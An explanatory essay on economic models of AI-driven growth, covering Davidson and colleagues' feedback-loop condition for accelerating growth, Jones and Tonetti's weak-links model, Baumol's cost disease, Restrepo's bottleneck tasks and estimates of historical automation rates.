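Davidson and colleagues published the full model in 2026. It has four kinds of work: producing goods and services, improving AI software, improving computer hardware, and all other research, which raises TFP. In each, AI does a share of the tasks and people do the rest. The amount of *AI labour* available equals software efficiency times the number of chips times the calculations each chip can do.

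Technological and economic feedback connect these activities. In the technological feedback, better software supplies more AI labour, which can design better software and better chips, and better chips run more AI labour. In the economic feedback, people can spend more on chips, other machines and research when AI raises output.

Money can flow around this loop without visibly affecting national output. Cunningham and colleagues note that output in such a model can also represent a single AI company's revenue. As the company's systems improve, it earns more and buys more chips, which they think is clearly happening already. An AI company can grow this way for a while by winning a larger share of existing spending, but eventually its growth depends on the economy's growth.

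### The condition for accelerating growth

In an equation for the whole system, fY, fS, fH and fA are the shares of tasks that AI does in production, software research, hardware research and general research. (In earlier sections, f was the income share of fixed inputs.) The returns to research in the last three are rS, rH and rA, and 1 − α is still the labour share. Growth is super-exponential if

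fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

To see where this comes from, suppose that AI labour rises by 1%. AI does a share fS of software research, so effective research effort there rises by fS%, and software improves by fS·rS% in the long run. By the same reasoning, chips improve by fH·rH% and TFP by fA·rA%. That rise in TFP raises output by fA·rA/(1−α)% once capital has grown to match. The extra AI labour also adds fY% to output directly, because AI does some production tasks.

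The higher output pays for proportionally more chips. AI labour therefore rises again, by the sum of the gains in software, chip quality and output, which is the left side of the condition. If the sum is 0.6, the original 1% increase leads to another of 0.6%, then 0.36%, and the effect fades. If the sum is above one, each increase is larger than the last.

Davidson and colleagues use a labour share of 0.6 and returns of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research. With these values, the condition is easy to calculate by hand.

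| Work that AI does | Weight in the sum | 13% of tasks everywhere | All software research, 5% of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Sum | | 0.98 | 1.33 |

The exact threshold for equal automation everywhere is 13.3%, so 13% gives a sum slightly below one. Hardware research contributes two thirds of that sum. In the last column, automating software research is enough by itself to bring the economy to the threshold, and a little automation elsewhere pushes it well above.

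Automation short of the threshold still raises growth. With 8% of tasks automated everywhere, the sum is 0.6, and the successive rounds (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) add up to 2.5 times the original push. At 12%, the total is about ten times the original push. The real gain is a bit smaller because the growing human workforce does fewer of the tasks. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that doubling long-run growth would require 8% automation.

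According to the same summary, automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in production. By the weights in the table, it has only five times the effect of automating a production task, and roughly ten times the effect of automating a task in general research.

It is hard to say how close the world is to either case. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If AI did 26% of all software research in the model's sense, it would still have to do about 11% of the tasks in the other three kinds of work to reach the threshold. But the share of work that AI completes under supervision at one company is not fS, and nobody has measured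 the other shares comparably.

### How much harder ideas have become to find

The hardware and general research values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Many growth models assume that this ratio is constant.

US data contradict that assumption. In their 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. By this measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1% a year.

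Averages for a whole economy could be misleading, though. If companies kept inventing new products, researchers might be spread over more of them while each stayed as productive as ever at improving any one product. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual technologies. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the companies they examined.

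Their best-known example is the computer chip. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet this field has the highest returns to research in the model, which may seem odd.

The explanation is how much progress the research produced. Research productivity for chips fell by 6.8% a year, but chip density rose by about 35% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives β, the difficulty of finding further ideas, as about 0.2. With λ = 1, the returns to research, r, are 1/0.2 = 5. This means that each doubling of chip density takes about 15% more research than the last, which over 21 doublings compounds to roughly the 18-fold increase in research seen in the data. For the whole economy, progress was far slower and β is 3.1, so r is 0.32.

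Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 draft, objects to the word "harder". It argues that the latest doubling of chip density was a far larger step than the first, so it naturally took more people. The objection to the wording is fair, but it doesn't change the condition for accelerating growth, which depends on percentage gains.

The software value of about 1 draws on a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. The 2025 version of the model used estimates of 0.825 for a chess engine and about 1.3 for other software. As the previous section explained, the true value could easily be above or below 1.

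### Six years, nine years or sixteen

The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how soon. To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues simulated the model, starting from recent trends in AI progress.

| Automation | Sum in the condition | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 20% of tasks everywhere | 1.51 | about 9 |
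| 15% of tasks everywhere | 1.13 | about 16 |

The paper's figure caption gives the times for the last two rows in this order, but the main text reverses them. The caption must be right, because more automation speeds up growth in this model.

A higher sum does not always bring an earlier singularity. Automating all software research leads to a singularity sooner than automating 20% of everything, even though its sum is lower, probably because software already improves quickly. The compute needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, whereas TFP grows by about 1% a year. Davidson and colleagues note that output might take many decades to diverge if the sum is just above the threshold.

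The six-year result also depends mostly on gains in software efficiency. With 5% automation in production and general research, a 1% increase in AI labour raises output by about 0.08% in the long run (0.05 + 0.03). A thousandfold increase in AI labour therefore raises output by about 70%, and a tenfold increase in output requires roughly ten trillion times as much AI labour. The equations allow AI labour to grow that much because they set no limit on software efficiency.

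Real software can only be improved so far. Cunningham and colleagues note that a low-level program already using a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Improvements can also be uneven. Suppose that training an AI system involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI learns to make only one of them more efficient. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, the total would fall only by half. AI progress would then come in spurts, and one spurt might end long before it had much effect on output. So the simulation gives little reason to expect the wider economy to be growing explosively within six years, even if AI took over all software research tomorrow.

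### Investment

The saving rate does not appear in the condition, because capital eventually grows in proportion to output whether people save a lot or a little. It does affect the timing, and the baseline simulations assume implausibly high rates of investment.

In the earlier example, an economy's capital is worth three years of output and 5% of it wears out annually. For capital to keep pace with output, growth of 3% a year requires investing 24% of output, growth of 10% requires 45%, and growth of 20% requires 75%. Growth of 30% would require investing more than the economy produces. Output could grow faster than capital for a while, or better technology could make capital more productive, but a simulation in which investment is never scarce will reach the singularity too early. An alternative calibration in the paper's Appendix C gives slower growth.

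The economic feedback is probably also slow because someone has to sell the extra output, order the chips and build the data centres. Cunningham and colleagues leave this feedback out of their main calibration, partly because they expect it to be slower than the loop within AI research. Including it would also require five more elasticities, such as how strongly output responds to AI's abilities.

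### If chips stop improving so easily

The low threshold of 13% depends heavily on hardware. If returns to hardware research really are 5, growth would accelerate if AI did just over a fifth of that research and nothing else. That seems too easy, and there are good reasons to doubt that returns will stay at 5.

The estimate describes several decades in which engineers shrank transistors at a steady rate. They cannot keep shrinking them indefinitely, since a transistor is made of atoms, and other ways of improving chips may yield less. The estimate could also be too high for those decades. Engineers design chips with software that runs on earlier chips, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from better computers.

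The table shows how the results change with lower returns to hardware research when the other values stay the same. The last column gives the software returns that would be enough for acceleration if AI did all software research and 5% of everything else.

| Returns to hardware research | Threshold for equal automation everywhere | Software returns needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.82 |
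| 1 | 28% | 0.87 |
| 0.32, as for general research | 35% | 0.91 |

Even in the bottom row, growth would accelerate long before AI could do most tasks. Doubts about hardware therefore raise the threshold for acceleration, but the main result still holds. These doubts matter less if AI does all software research, because the outcome then depends mainly on the returns to software, which are disputed.

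Forethought's rough 2025 estimates put the chance that each loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for chip production. Chip production may have the highest odds because building a second factory doesn't require new ideas. The estimates draw on early mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the model's four creators, so they don't independently support the model.

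### How easily AI can stand in for people

The most important assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. In that case, if AI did 15% of production tasks and did a thousand times as much of each, output would rise to 2.8 times its previous level, even if people did no more work than before. With an elasticity of ½, output would rise by only 18%, and unlimited AI labour would add almost nothing more.

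Recent trends make an elasticity of one look doubtful. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year. If both apply to the work AI does for the economy, AI labour is growing about tenfold a year. With an elasticity of one, AI that did 5% of production tasks would add about 7% a year to output, even if firms built no other capital to go with it. But output growth is still close to normal, so either AI does far less than 5% of the work in the model's sense, or the value of its work falls as that work becomes abundant.

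Davidson and colleagues describe their result as a statement about what is possible. They say that whether growth accelerates, and how fast, will depend on the tasks that humans still do, physical limits on building compute, and the pace of automation. In an extension of the model, they also argue that automating new tasks fast enough can overcome the drag from the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti, who assume an elasticity well below one, find that growth accelerates remarkably slowly.

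## How tasks that only people can do hold back output

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, total output stays finite even if machines do unlimited amounts of some tasks, because the other tasks limit it. This is the main argument against accelerating growth.

### What it is worth to do part of the work perfectly

Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which AI does some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, while nothing changes in the rest.

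In the task formula from the first section, output raised to the power (σ−1)/σ is a sum with one part for each group. In competitive markets, each group's fraction of that sum equals its share of total spending. If the first group's share is s, its fraction is s and the other's is 1 − s. When σ is below one, the power is negative, so the first group's part shrinks to zero as its output goes to infinity. Only 1 − s of the sum is left, which means that

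new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is easiest to check at σ = ½, where the power is −1 and the sum equals one divided by output. Software is about 2% of US GDP. Unlimited free software would remove 2% of the sum, so output would rise to 1/0.98 times its old level, a gain of about 2%.

| Work that AI does perfectly | σ = 0.3 | σ = ½ | σ = ¾ | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 | no limit |
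| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | no limit |
| 95% of all work | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | no limit |

*Output as a multiple of its old level.*

Cognitive work here means anything a remote worker could do with a computer, which Jones and Tonetti assume accounts for half of workers' pay. At their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by 19% if machines did all of this work perfectly (the paper gives 18%). A tenfold rise in output would require machines to do 99.5% of all work perfectly.

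The last column implies that free software alone could make output infinite, which looks absurd. Jones and Tonetti see this as a reason to think σ is below one. But real machines do finite amounts of work, and with σ at one, a thousand times as much software would raise output by only 15%. The value of σ matters more for larger parts of the economy. A thousand times as much cognitive work would raise output tenfold with σ at one, but by no more than 19% with σ at 0.3.

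Small changes in σ also matter. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the published version of Jones's essay counts cognitive labour as half of all inputs but finds that replacing it would raise GDP by only 19%. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2 and 35% if σ is 0.3.

All of these gains exclude what displaced workers would produce in their next jobs. If every office worker could move to the remaining work and do it as well as the people already there, perfect automation of cognitive work would raise output by 48% instead of 19%, even without any new equipment. That assumption is too optimistic for the first few years, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, but over decades 19% is probably too low.

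### Evidence that σ is low

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One review of many such studies argues for an average elasticity of 0.3, and recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because it leaves out cases where a firm gives a machine a task that a person used to do.

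The other evidence comes from computers. Since the 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50 million-fold. If more computing could easily make up for a shortage of other things, the share of income going to the owners of computers should have risen. It did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but has since fallen to 3.0%, because the price of computing has fallen faster than firms' use of it has grown.

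This is good evidence that σ has been below one, but weaker evidence for a particular value. In the table's bottom row, the gain is 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3 and 20-fold if σ is ½. Past elasticities also come from an economy where people did much of the work. If nearly everything else became free, firms would have a much stronger reason to redesign their products to rely less on the few tasks that still needed people.

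### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also make growth slow down over time. The economist William Baumol described the mechanism, now called *Baumol's cost disease*, in 1967. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' wages have risen along with everyone else's, because otherwise few people would cut hair for a living. Haircuts have therefore become expensive compared with machine-made goods.

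Suppose people spend half their income on machine-made goods, whose output grows 10% a year, and half on human services, whose output grows 0.5% a year. Total growth is the spending-weighted average of the two rates, so it starts at about 5%. If σ is ½, the price of machine-made goods falls faster than people's purchases of them rise. After about 25 years, output of these goods has risen tenfold relative to services, but people spend only 9% of their income on them. Total growth has fallen to 1.4% a year, although both sectors are still growing as fast as before.

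Aghion and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. Their model assumes that machines and people each have constant productivity at a given task, and that machines take over more tasks at a pace the model takes as given. They conclude that bottlenecks may limit growth, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

A 2024 paper by Benjamin Jones and X. Liu also accounts for improvements in the machines themselves. Capital's share of income rises when machines take over more tasks but falls when they get better at tasks they already do, as it has for computers. If these two effects balance, growth can be steady for a long time even though machines keep improving and automation is far from complete. That could help explain why a century of automation has not raised the growth rate.

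### Three long-run outcomes

What happens in the long run depends on whether people's share of the tasks falls to zero, and how quickly. Call that share h, and suppose that machines do the other tasks in unlimited amounts while all workers concentrate on what is left. If h halves, twice as many people can work on each remaining task. That alone would double output, even if no task could make up for another. If tasks can partly replace each other, output more than doubles. In Jones and Tonetti's model, when people are equally productive at every task,

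output per worker = q·(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

where q is people's productivity at the tasks they still do. The exponent is larger than in the earlier formula because displaced workers now move to other tasks. If h falls by x% a year, then

growth in output per worker = growth in q + x/(1 − σ)

This is an upper limit, since real machines never do unlimited work, but it makes the long-run outcomes easy to see.

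In the first case, machines can never do some of the tasks, say 5%. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Once h reaches 5%, x is zero, and growth falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by judgement to fit the slow improvement they find in past data. An economy in which machines did 95% of the tasks would be much richer than today's but would grow at a quarter of the present rate. Nearly all income would go to workers, because only their work would still be scarce.

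In the second case, machines take over every task by some finite date. Output is then proportional to capital, as in the Y = AK economy, and growth accelerates without limit because the machines keep improving.

In the third case, h keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it, and the result depends on x. If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, growth settles at a constant rate. If the percentage keeps rising, growth accelerates, and if it falls to zero, growth slows as in the first case. Jones and Tonetti constructed examples of both explosive and finite growth.

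The three cases can look almost the same for decades, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation. So a period of accelerating growth would not show that the acceleration will last.

### Which tasks are really essential

Jones and Tonetti use the same σ for all tasks. When σ is below one, every task is essential, from growing food to designing greeting cards. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, instead separates *bottleneck* work from *supplementary* work. A task is a bottleneck if holding its amount fixed would either cap output or make the task's value rise without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order. A task is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of the task stays fixed and its value stays bounded. Restrepo's examples include literature, hospitality, customer support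 and possibly academic economics.

Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of human work, and that compute then grows without limit. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all bottleneck work. If only people did one bottleneck task while compute expanded everything else, that task would become more and more valuable until it was worth using however much compute was needed to automate it. Some supplementary work may stay with people because it is not valuable enough to automate.

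People's work would then add to the work of machines instead of limiting it. Output would grow as fast as compute, and a worker could earn no more than the cost of the compute needed to do the same job. If the world's computers could do 99 times as much work as all its people, labour's share of income would be at most about 1%. In the first case above, workers end up with nearly all income. The results differ because only the first case assumes that some essential task is impossible for machines at any price.

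Restrepo also finds that growth would not keep accelerating even if AI did all the science. If β, which measures how hard it is to find new ideas, is 3, output would grow a third faster than compute. But this result assumes that compute grows at a constant rate. If higher output paid for more chips, as in the feedback loops described in earlier sections, growth could accelerate.

Radiology shows how hard it is to predict which tasks are essential. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. In slides from February 2026, Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable.

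But how people organise work today is a poor guide to which tasks are essential. The laundry in the first section stopped needing someone to iron its shirts once the new machine left fewer creases. Jones and Tonetti's model counts such changes as new ways of doing an old task, so a machine can take over a task by providing what the customer wanted, without having to copy what a person does.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, also point out that AI may not have to do every task. It would be enough to automate a set of tasks that could expand output indefinitely by themselves, and in one of their examples that set contains a single task. The economy must then be able to do without the other tasks at a bounded loss of output, which Jones and Tonetti's formula rules out when σ is below one.

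### Physical work and human company

Physical work is the most obvious candidate for a lasting weak link. Under *Moravec's paradox*, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution refined human walking, vision and dexterity over millions of years, but did not prepare people for chess or long division. Robots took over spot-welding and spray-painting in car plants, where each movement repeats in a space designed for the machine, but an electrician rewiring an old building faces a different layout behind every wall.

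*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model. In its example, cognitive and physical work each have an exponent of ½ in the production function, and an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work. If compute grows 22% a year, machines can do all cognitive work after about 12 years, but all physical work only after 92. In between, workers get half of all income. If machines can never do some essential physical task, workers keep that half permanently.

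The 92-year figure depends mostly on how fast compute is assumed to grow. If compute kept doubling every seven months, as it has recently, the wait would be about 16 years. But Bara's example has only about 500,000 full-time workers, and replacing several billion would add roughly seven years to those 16. The compute needed for physical work is also a rough guess, so the example is better evidence that physical work could lag by decades than of how long the lag would be.

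Bara's example also sets σ at one, which makes the physical bottleneck fairly mild. Growth in compute alone would raise output by about 10% a year while people still did all the physical work. If σ were 0.3 instead, extra cognitive work would soon add very little, and growth would fall towards the rate at which physical work improved. People who agree about what robots can do could therefore still disagree about growth if they assume different values of σ.

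Some work may stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom faster machines can't replace because fans care about human struggle and achievement. Restrepo doubts that this preference extends to most services. A patient might choose a human therapist over a slightly worse machine, but perhaps not over a system that matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour.

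A preference for human service limits growth only if people keep wanting more of it as they get richer. Carers and kindergarten teachers are a stronger example than athletes, because each can look after only a few people at a time, while any number of people can watch the same race. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that as incomes rise, people shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment. If they wanted human beings to provide these services, Baumol's effect would be stronger than in a model where people divide their spending the same way at every income.

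### How fast the remaining tasks would have to disappear

The main counter-argument, from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, is that the set of weak links may shrink fast enough for growth to accelerate anyway. The growth equation above gives a rough idea of how fast that would have to be. With σ at 0.3 and people improving by 0.5% a year, output per worker could grow by up to 3.4% a year if machines took over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. That 2% is close to the rate of automation Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950. For growth of 30% a year, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks each year, and that fraction would have to keep rising for growth to keep accelerating.

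AI could plausibly speed up automation, because one general system can learn many kinds of work, whereas engineers had to design most earlier machines for a single purpose. The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, well above Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because it puts automation earlier than they do.

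Apparent limits on AI have also proved temporary. In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about unfamiliar rules, as an example of a task on which AI might need vastly more compute to outdo people. The best AI score was then 16%, against a human average of 62%. Later models have scored far higher. But the puzzles involve no physical work or human contact, so the scores are poor evidence of whether AI can do the tasks most likely to hold back output.

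The last tasks left to people may also be the slowest to automate, possibly because of a shortage of data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) study this in *Data-Driven Automation*, using a model where every task produces data as a by-product. Machines learn from these data and take over more tasks, which changes what the economy produces and therefore what data it generates.

In the basic version of this model, machines eventually do almost everything whenever σ is below one. Weak links help automation because the economy has to keep doing every task when none can easily replace another. Even tasks with little data therefore keep producing more of it for machines to learn from. When tasks can replace each other very easily, the economy may instead concentrate on those that machines already do well, and the rest may never be automated.

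Automation slows in the long run, though. If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, it might halve between year 10 and year 20, but take until year 40 to halve again. The percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year would then fall from 10% in year 10 to 2.5% in year 40, and keep falling towards zero. In the growth equation above, growth would then fall back to the rate at which people improve.

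Data from one task can also help automate another, and the model represents these links as a network. If every task connects to every other through some chain of tasks, machines eventually take over nearly all of them, whatever the value of σ. But machines could quickly take over a closely connected group, such as programming and data analysis, while data useful for nursing or building accumulated slowly.

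The result changes once people can invest in more machines. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output then becomes infinite in finite time, even if tasks are poor replacements for each other, machines wear out quickly and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. This happens because more machines produce more data, which make machines better at more tasks, and the data never wear out. The proof is a strong reply to the claim that a low σ is enough to prevent acceleration. But it assumes that data keep making machines better at every task, so it doesn't show whether some essential task will stay beyond them.

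## What seventy years of automation imply about the speed of change

In task models, growth depends heavily on how quickly machines take over the work people still do. Jones and Tonetti estimate this speed for the United States since 1950 and use the result to simulate the coming decades.

### What machines added to past growth

TFP in American private business grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti split this growth into machines getting better at the tasks they do, people getting better at theirs, and everything else, such as improvements in product quality.

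Automating a task does not immediately raise TFP. A farmer switches from workers to a threshing machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the workers, so the switch itself does not lower costs. TFP rises afterwards, as engineers keep improving the machine while people thresh no faster than before.

Automation also lets the same workforce do more of each remaining task, which raises output per worker even if nobody has become better at anything. The size of this effect depends on how many workers each automated task frees, which official statistics do not record. Jones and Tonetti therefore assume that newly automated tasks had used at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people did. They justify this by citing Moravec's paradox, which holds that the work that takes people the most effort is often easy for machines, so firms automate it early. The assumption is plausible,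 since firms also save most by automating expensive tasks, but nobody has tested it yet.

In private business, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on the tasks that were left should have raised their productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. The actual rise, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, was 2.3%. That leaves at most −0.1% a year for all other sources combined, including people getting better at individual tasks. Machines must therefore account for all TFP growth. Because only about 35% of income went to capital, they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

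The official data count better education as extra labour, not as TFP, so the large increase in schooling doesn't contradict the finding that people barely improved. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than one from 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Remaining human tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people, in points per year | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped |
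|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail, from 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

*The last two columns are minimum values.*

The last column comes from a thought experiment in which machines keep improving at their historical rates but take over no new tasks after the starting year. In private business, machines would have become extremely good at the third of tasks they already did in 1950, but the other two thirds would have held output back. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of reaching 42%, and at least 87% of TFP growth would not have happened.

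The 87% figure probably overstates how much lower growth would have been without further automation. Inventors who could not hand new tasks to machines would probably have looked for ways to help people do those tasks better, which the thought experiment rules out.

### Asking ChatGPT how much firms had automated

The results depend on the automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti estimated with Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that had existed throughout the period, then estimated how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. With every task weighted equally, the average automated share for private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

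These figures are hard to check. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The published prompt for the car industry also contains a question about what fraction of *farms* had automated each task, apparently left over from the prompt for agriculture. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results. Machines' lead in that version was at least five points, compared with at least three in the March version.

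The March version also includes a test of how much the results change with other inputs. For private business, it gives:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from better workers and other sources, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead over people, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost without further automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

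Automation remains important across this range of σ. At σ = 0.5, the loss from stopping automation exceeds 100% of TFP growth because TFP would have fallen without it. But the main finding nearly disappears if ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate. Machines would then need to have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and the same method would give a minimum loss from stopping automation of just a few percent of TFP growth. The true values could still be much higher, since these are minimums, but the data would no longer show it.

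An error of that size is possible. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that people gained new tasks roughly as fast as old ones were automated from 1947 to 1987, but only about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. If so, the net shift of work to machines was much slower than the gross shift. This estimate is not directly comparable with Jones and Tonetti's approach, which treats new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks. Still, halving the automation rate looks like a reasonable test.

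### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines then take over more tasks in production and research, which raises output and therefore funding for research. The returns to research, r, are one third.

The first simulation treats AI as a continuation of past automation, with machines keeping their 3.6-point lead. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. The 2075 date is probably too late, because if growth rises gradually, a 13% gain by 2060 implies that growth passes 2.5% before 2060. Either way, the acceleration would be hard to notice within a working life.

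For about 75 years, the economy follows nearly the same path whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February seminar at which Jones and Tonetti estimated that income would take about two centuries to become infinite, even with full automation.

In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve relative to people as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones called this case "Moore's Law Everywhere" in a May 2026 presentation, and the slides show faster growth for it than the March paper does.

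| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Past patterns continue** | | |
| Income above trend in 2060 | 13% | 15% |
| **Computer industry everywhere** | | |
| Growth at the start | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income in 2040, compared with trend | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. But even in the faster May version, growth in 2040 is less than half the explosive rate.

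The simulation starts in 2020 with growth above 4%, but actual US growth has stayed close to normal since then. Its dates are therefore better read as years since the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry, if it ever does. Growth would reach 10% to 13% after about 20 years, and automating the last weak links would take up to 40.

### How close the slow case is to a singularity

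The two simulations differ so much because their growth exponents fall on opposite sides of one. For this model, Jones and Tonetti give an approximation that amounts to

p ≈ (people's improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / initial growth of output

where x is the automation rate. If past patterns continue, people improve by 0.5% a year, x is 1.7%, σ is 0.3 and output initially grows 3%, including population growth. That makes p just under one. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4%, p is about two.

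In a fuller calculation, p is 0.95 in the slow case. If the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking towards zero, growth would eventually settle at 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 times population growth, or 19% a year if population grows 1% a year, though it would take a long time to reach that rate.

By the rough formula, raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.8% would push p above one, as would raising σ from 0.3 to 0.33. Neither number is known that precisely, and p was above one in the paper's January version but below one in the March version. That revision only lowered the projected income gain by 2060 from 19% to 13%, however. So the model is much more informative about the next few decades, if automation continues at its past rate, than about whether growth would accelerate forever.

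Values of p well above one do not bring a quick singularity either. In the computer case, the formula from the first section puts the singularity 23 years away, but in the full simulation it takes nearly 40 years to arrive because the remaining human tasks keep limiting output.

### What σ should be

Estimates of σ vary too much to show whether the exponent is above or below one. Jones and Tonetti used 0.3 in March 2026. Later that year, the newer version of their paper used 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor, while Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, used 0.5. That value goes back to an estimate of how easily three broad groups of occupations can replace one another. Korinek and colleagues also mention an occupation-based study with an estimate above one.

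If nothing else changes, the rough formula gives a p of about 0.9 when σ is 0.2 and 1.3 when σ is 0.5. So two models that Jones worked on in the same year use values of σ that put p on opposite sides of 1.

Estimates of σ between occupations are an imperfect guide to σ between tasks. An economy can employ more engineers and fewer accountants without much loss, but a bridge still needs both a design and a foundation. This is a reason to expect σ to be lower between tasks than between occupations.

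### What a single stock of ideas leaves out

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing in the January model is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years earlier. The model omits *directed innovation*, among other things. A single stock of ideas improves all its machines in fixed proportions, so a shortage of nurses does not lead inventors to work on nursing robots. In reality, the more a weak link holds back output, the more money inventors can make by removing it.

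This objection is partly right. Firms have always had reasons to automate expensive tasks, and the historical automation rate already reflects their efforts. But those reasons grow stronger as the remaining human tasks take up a larger share of spending, and the model does not account for research shifting towards those tasks in response.

Coey also points out that the model cannot represent AI improving itself, because it does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. AI might also change the equation for new ideas, for instance by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If this lowered β, the difficulty of finding new ideas, from 3 to 2, r would rise from one third to one half, and p in the slow case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Coey acknowledges that the evidence for such a change is mostly anecdotal so far.

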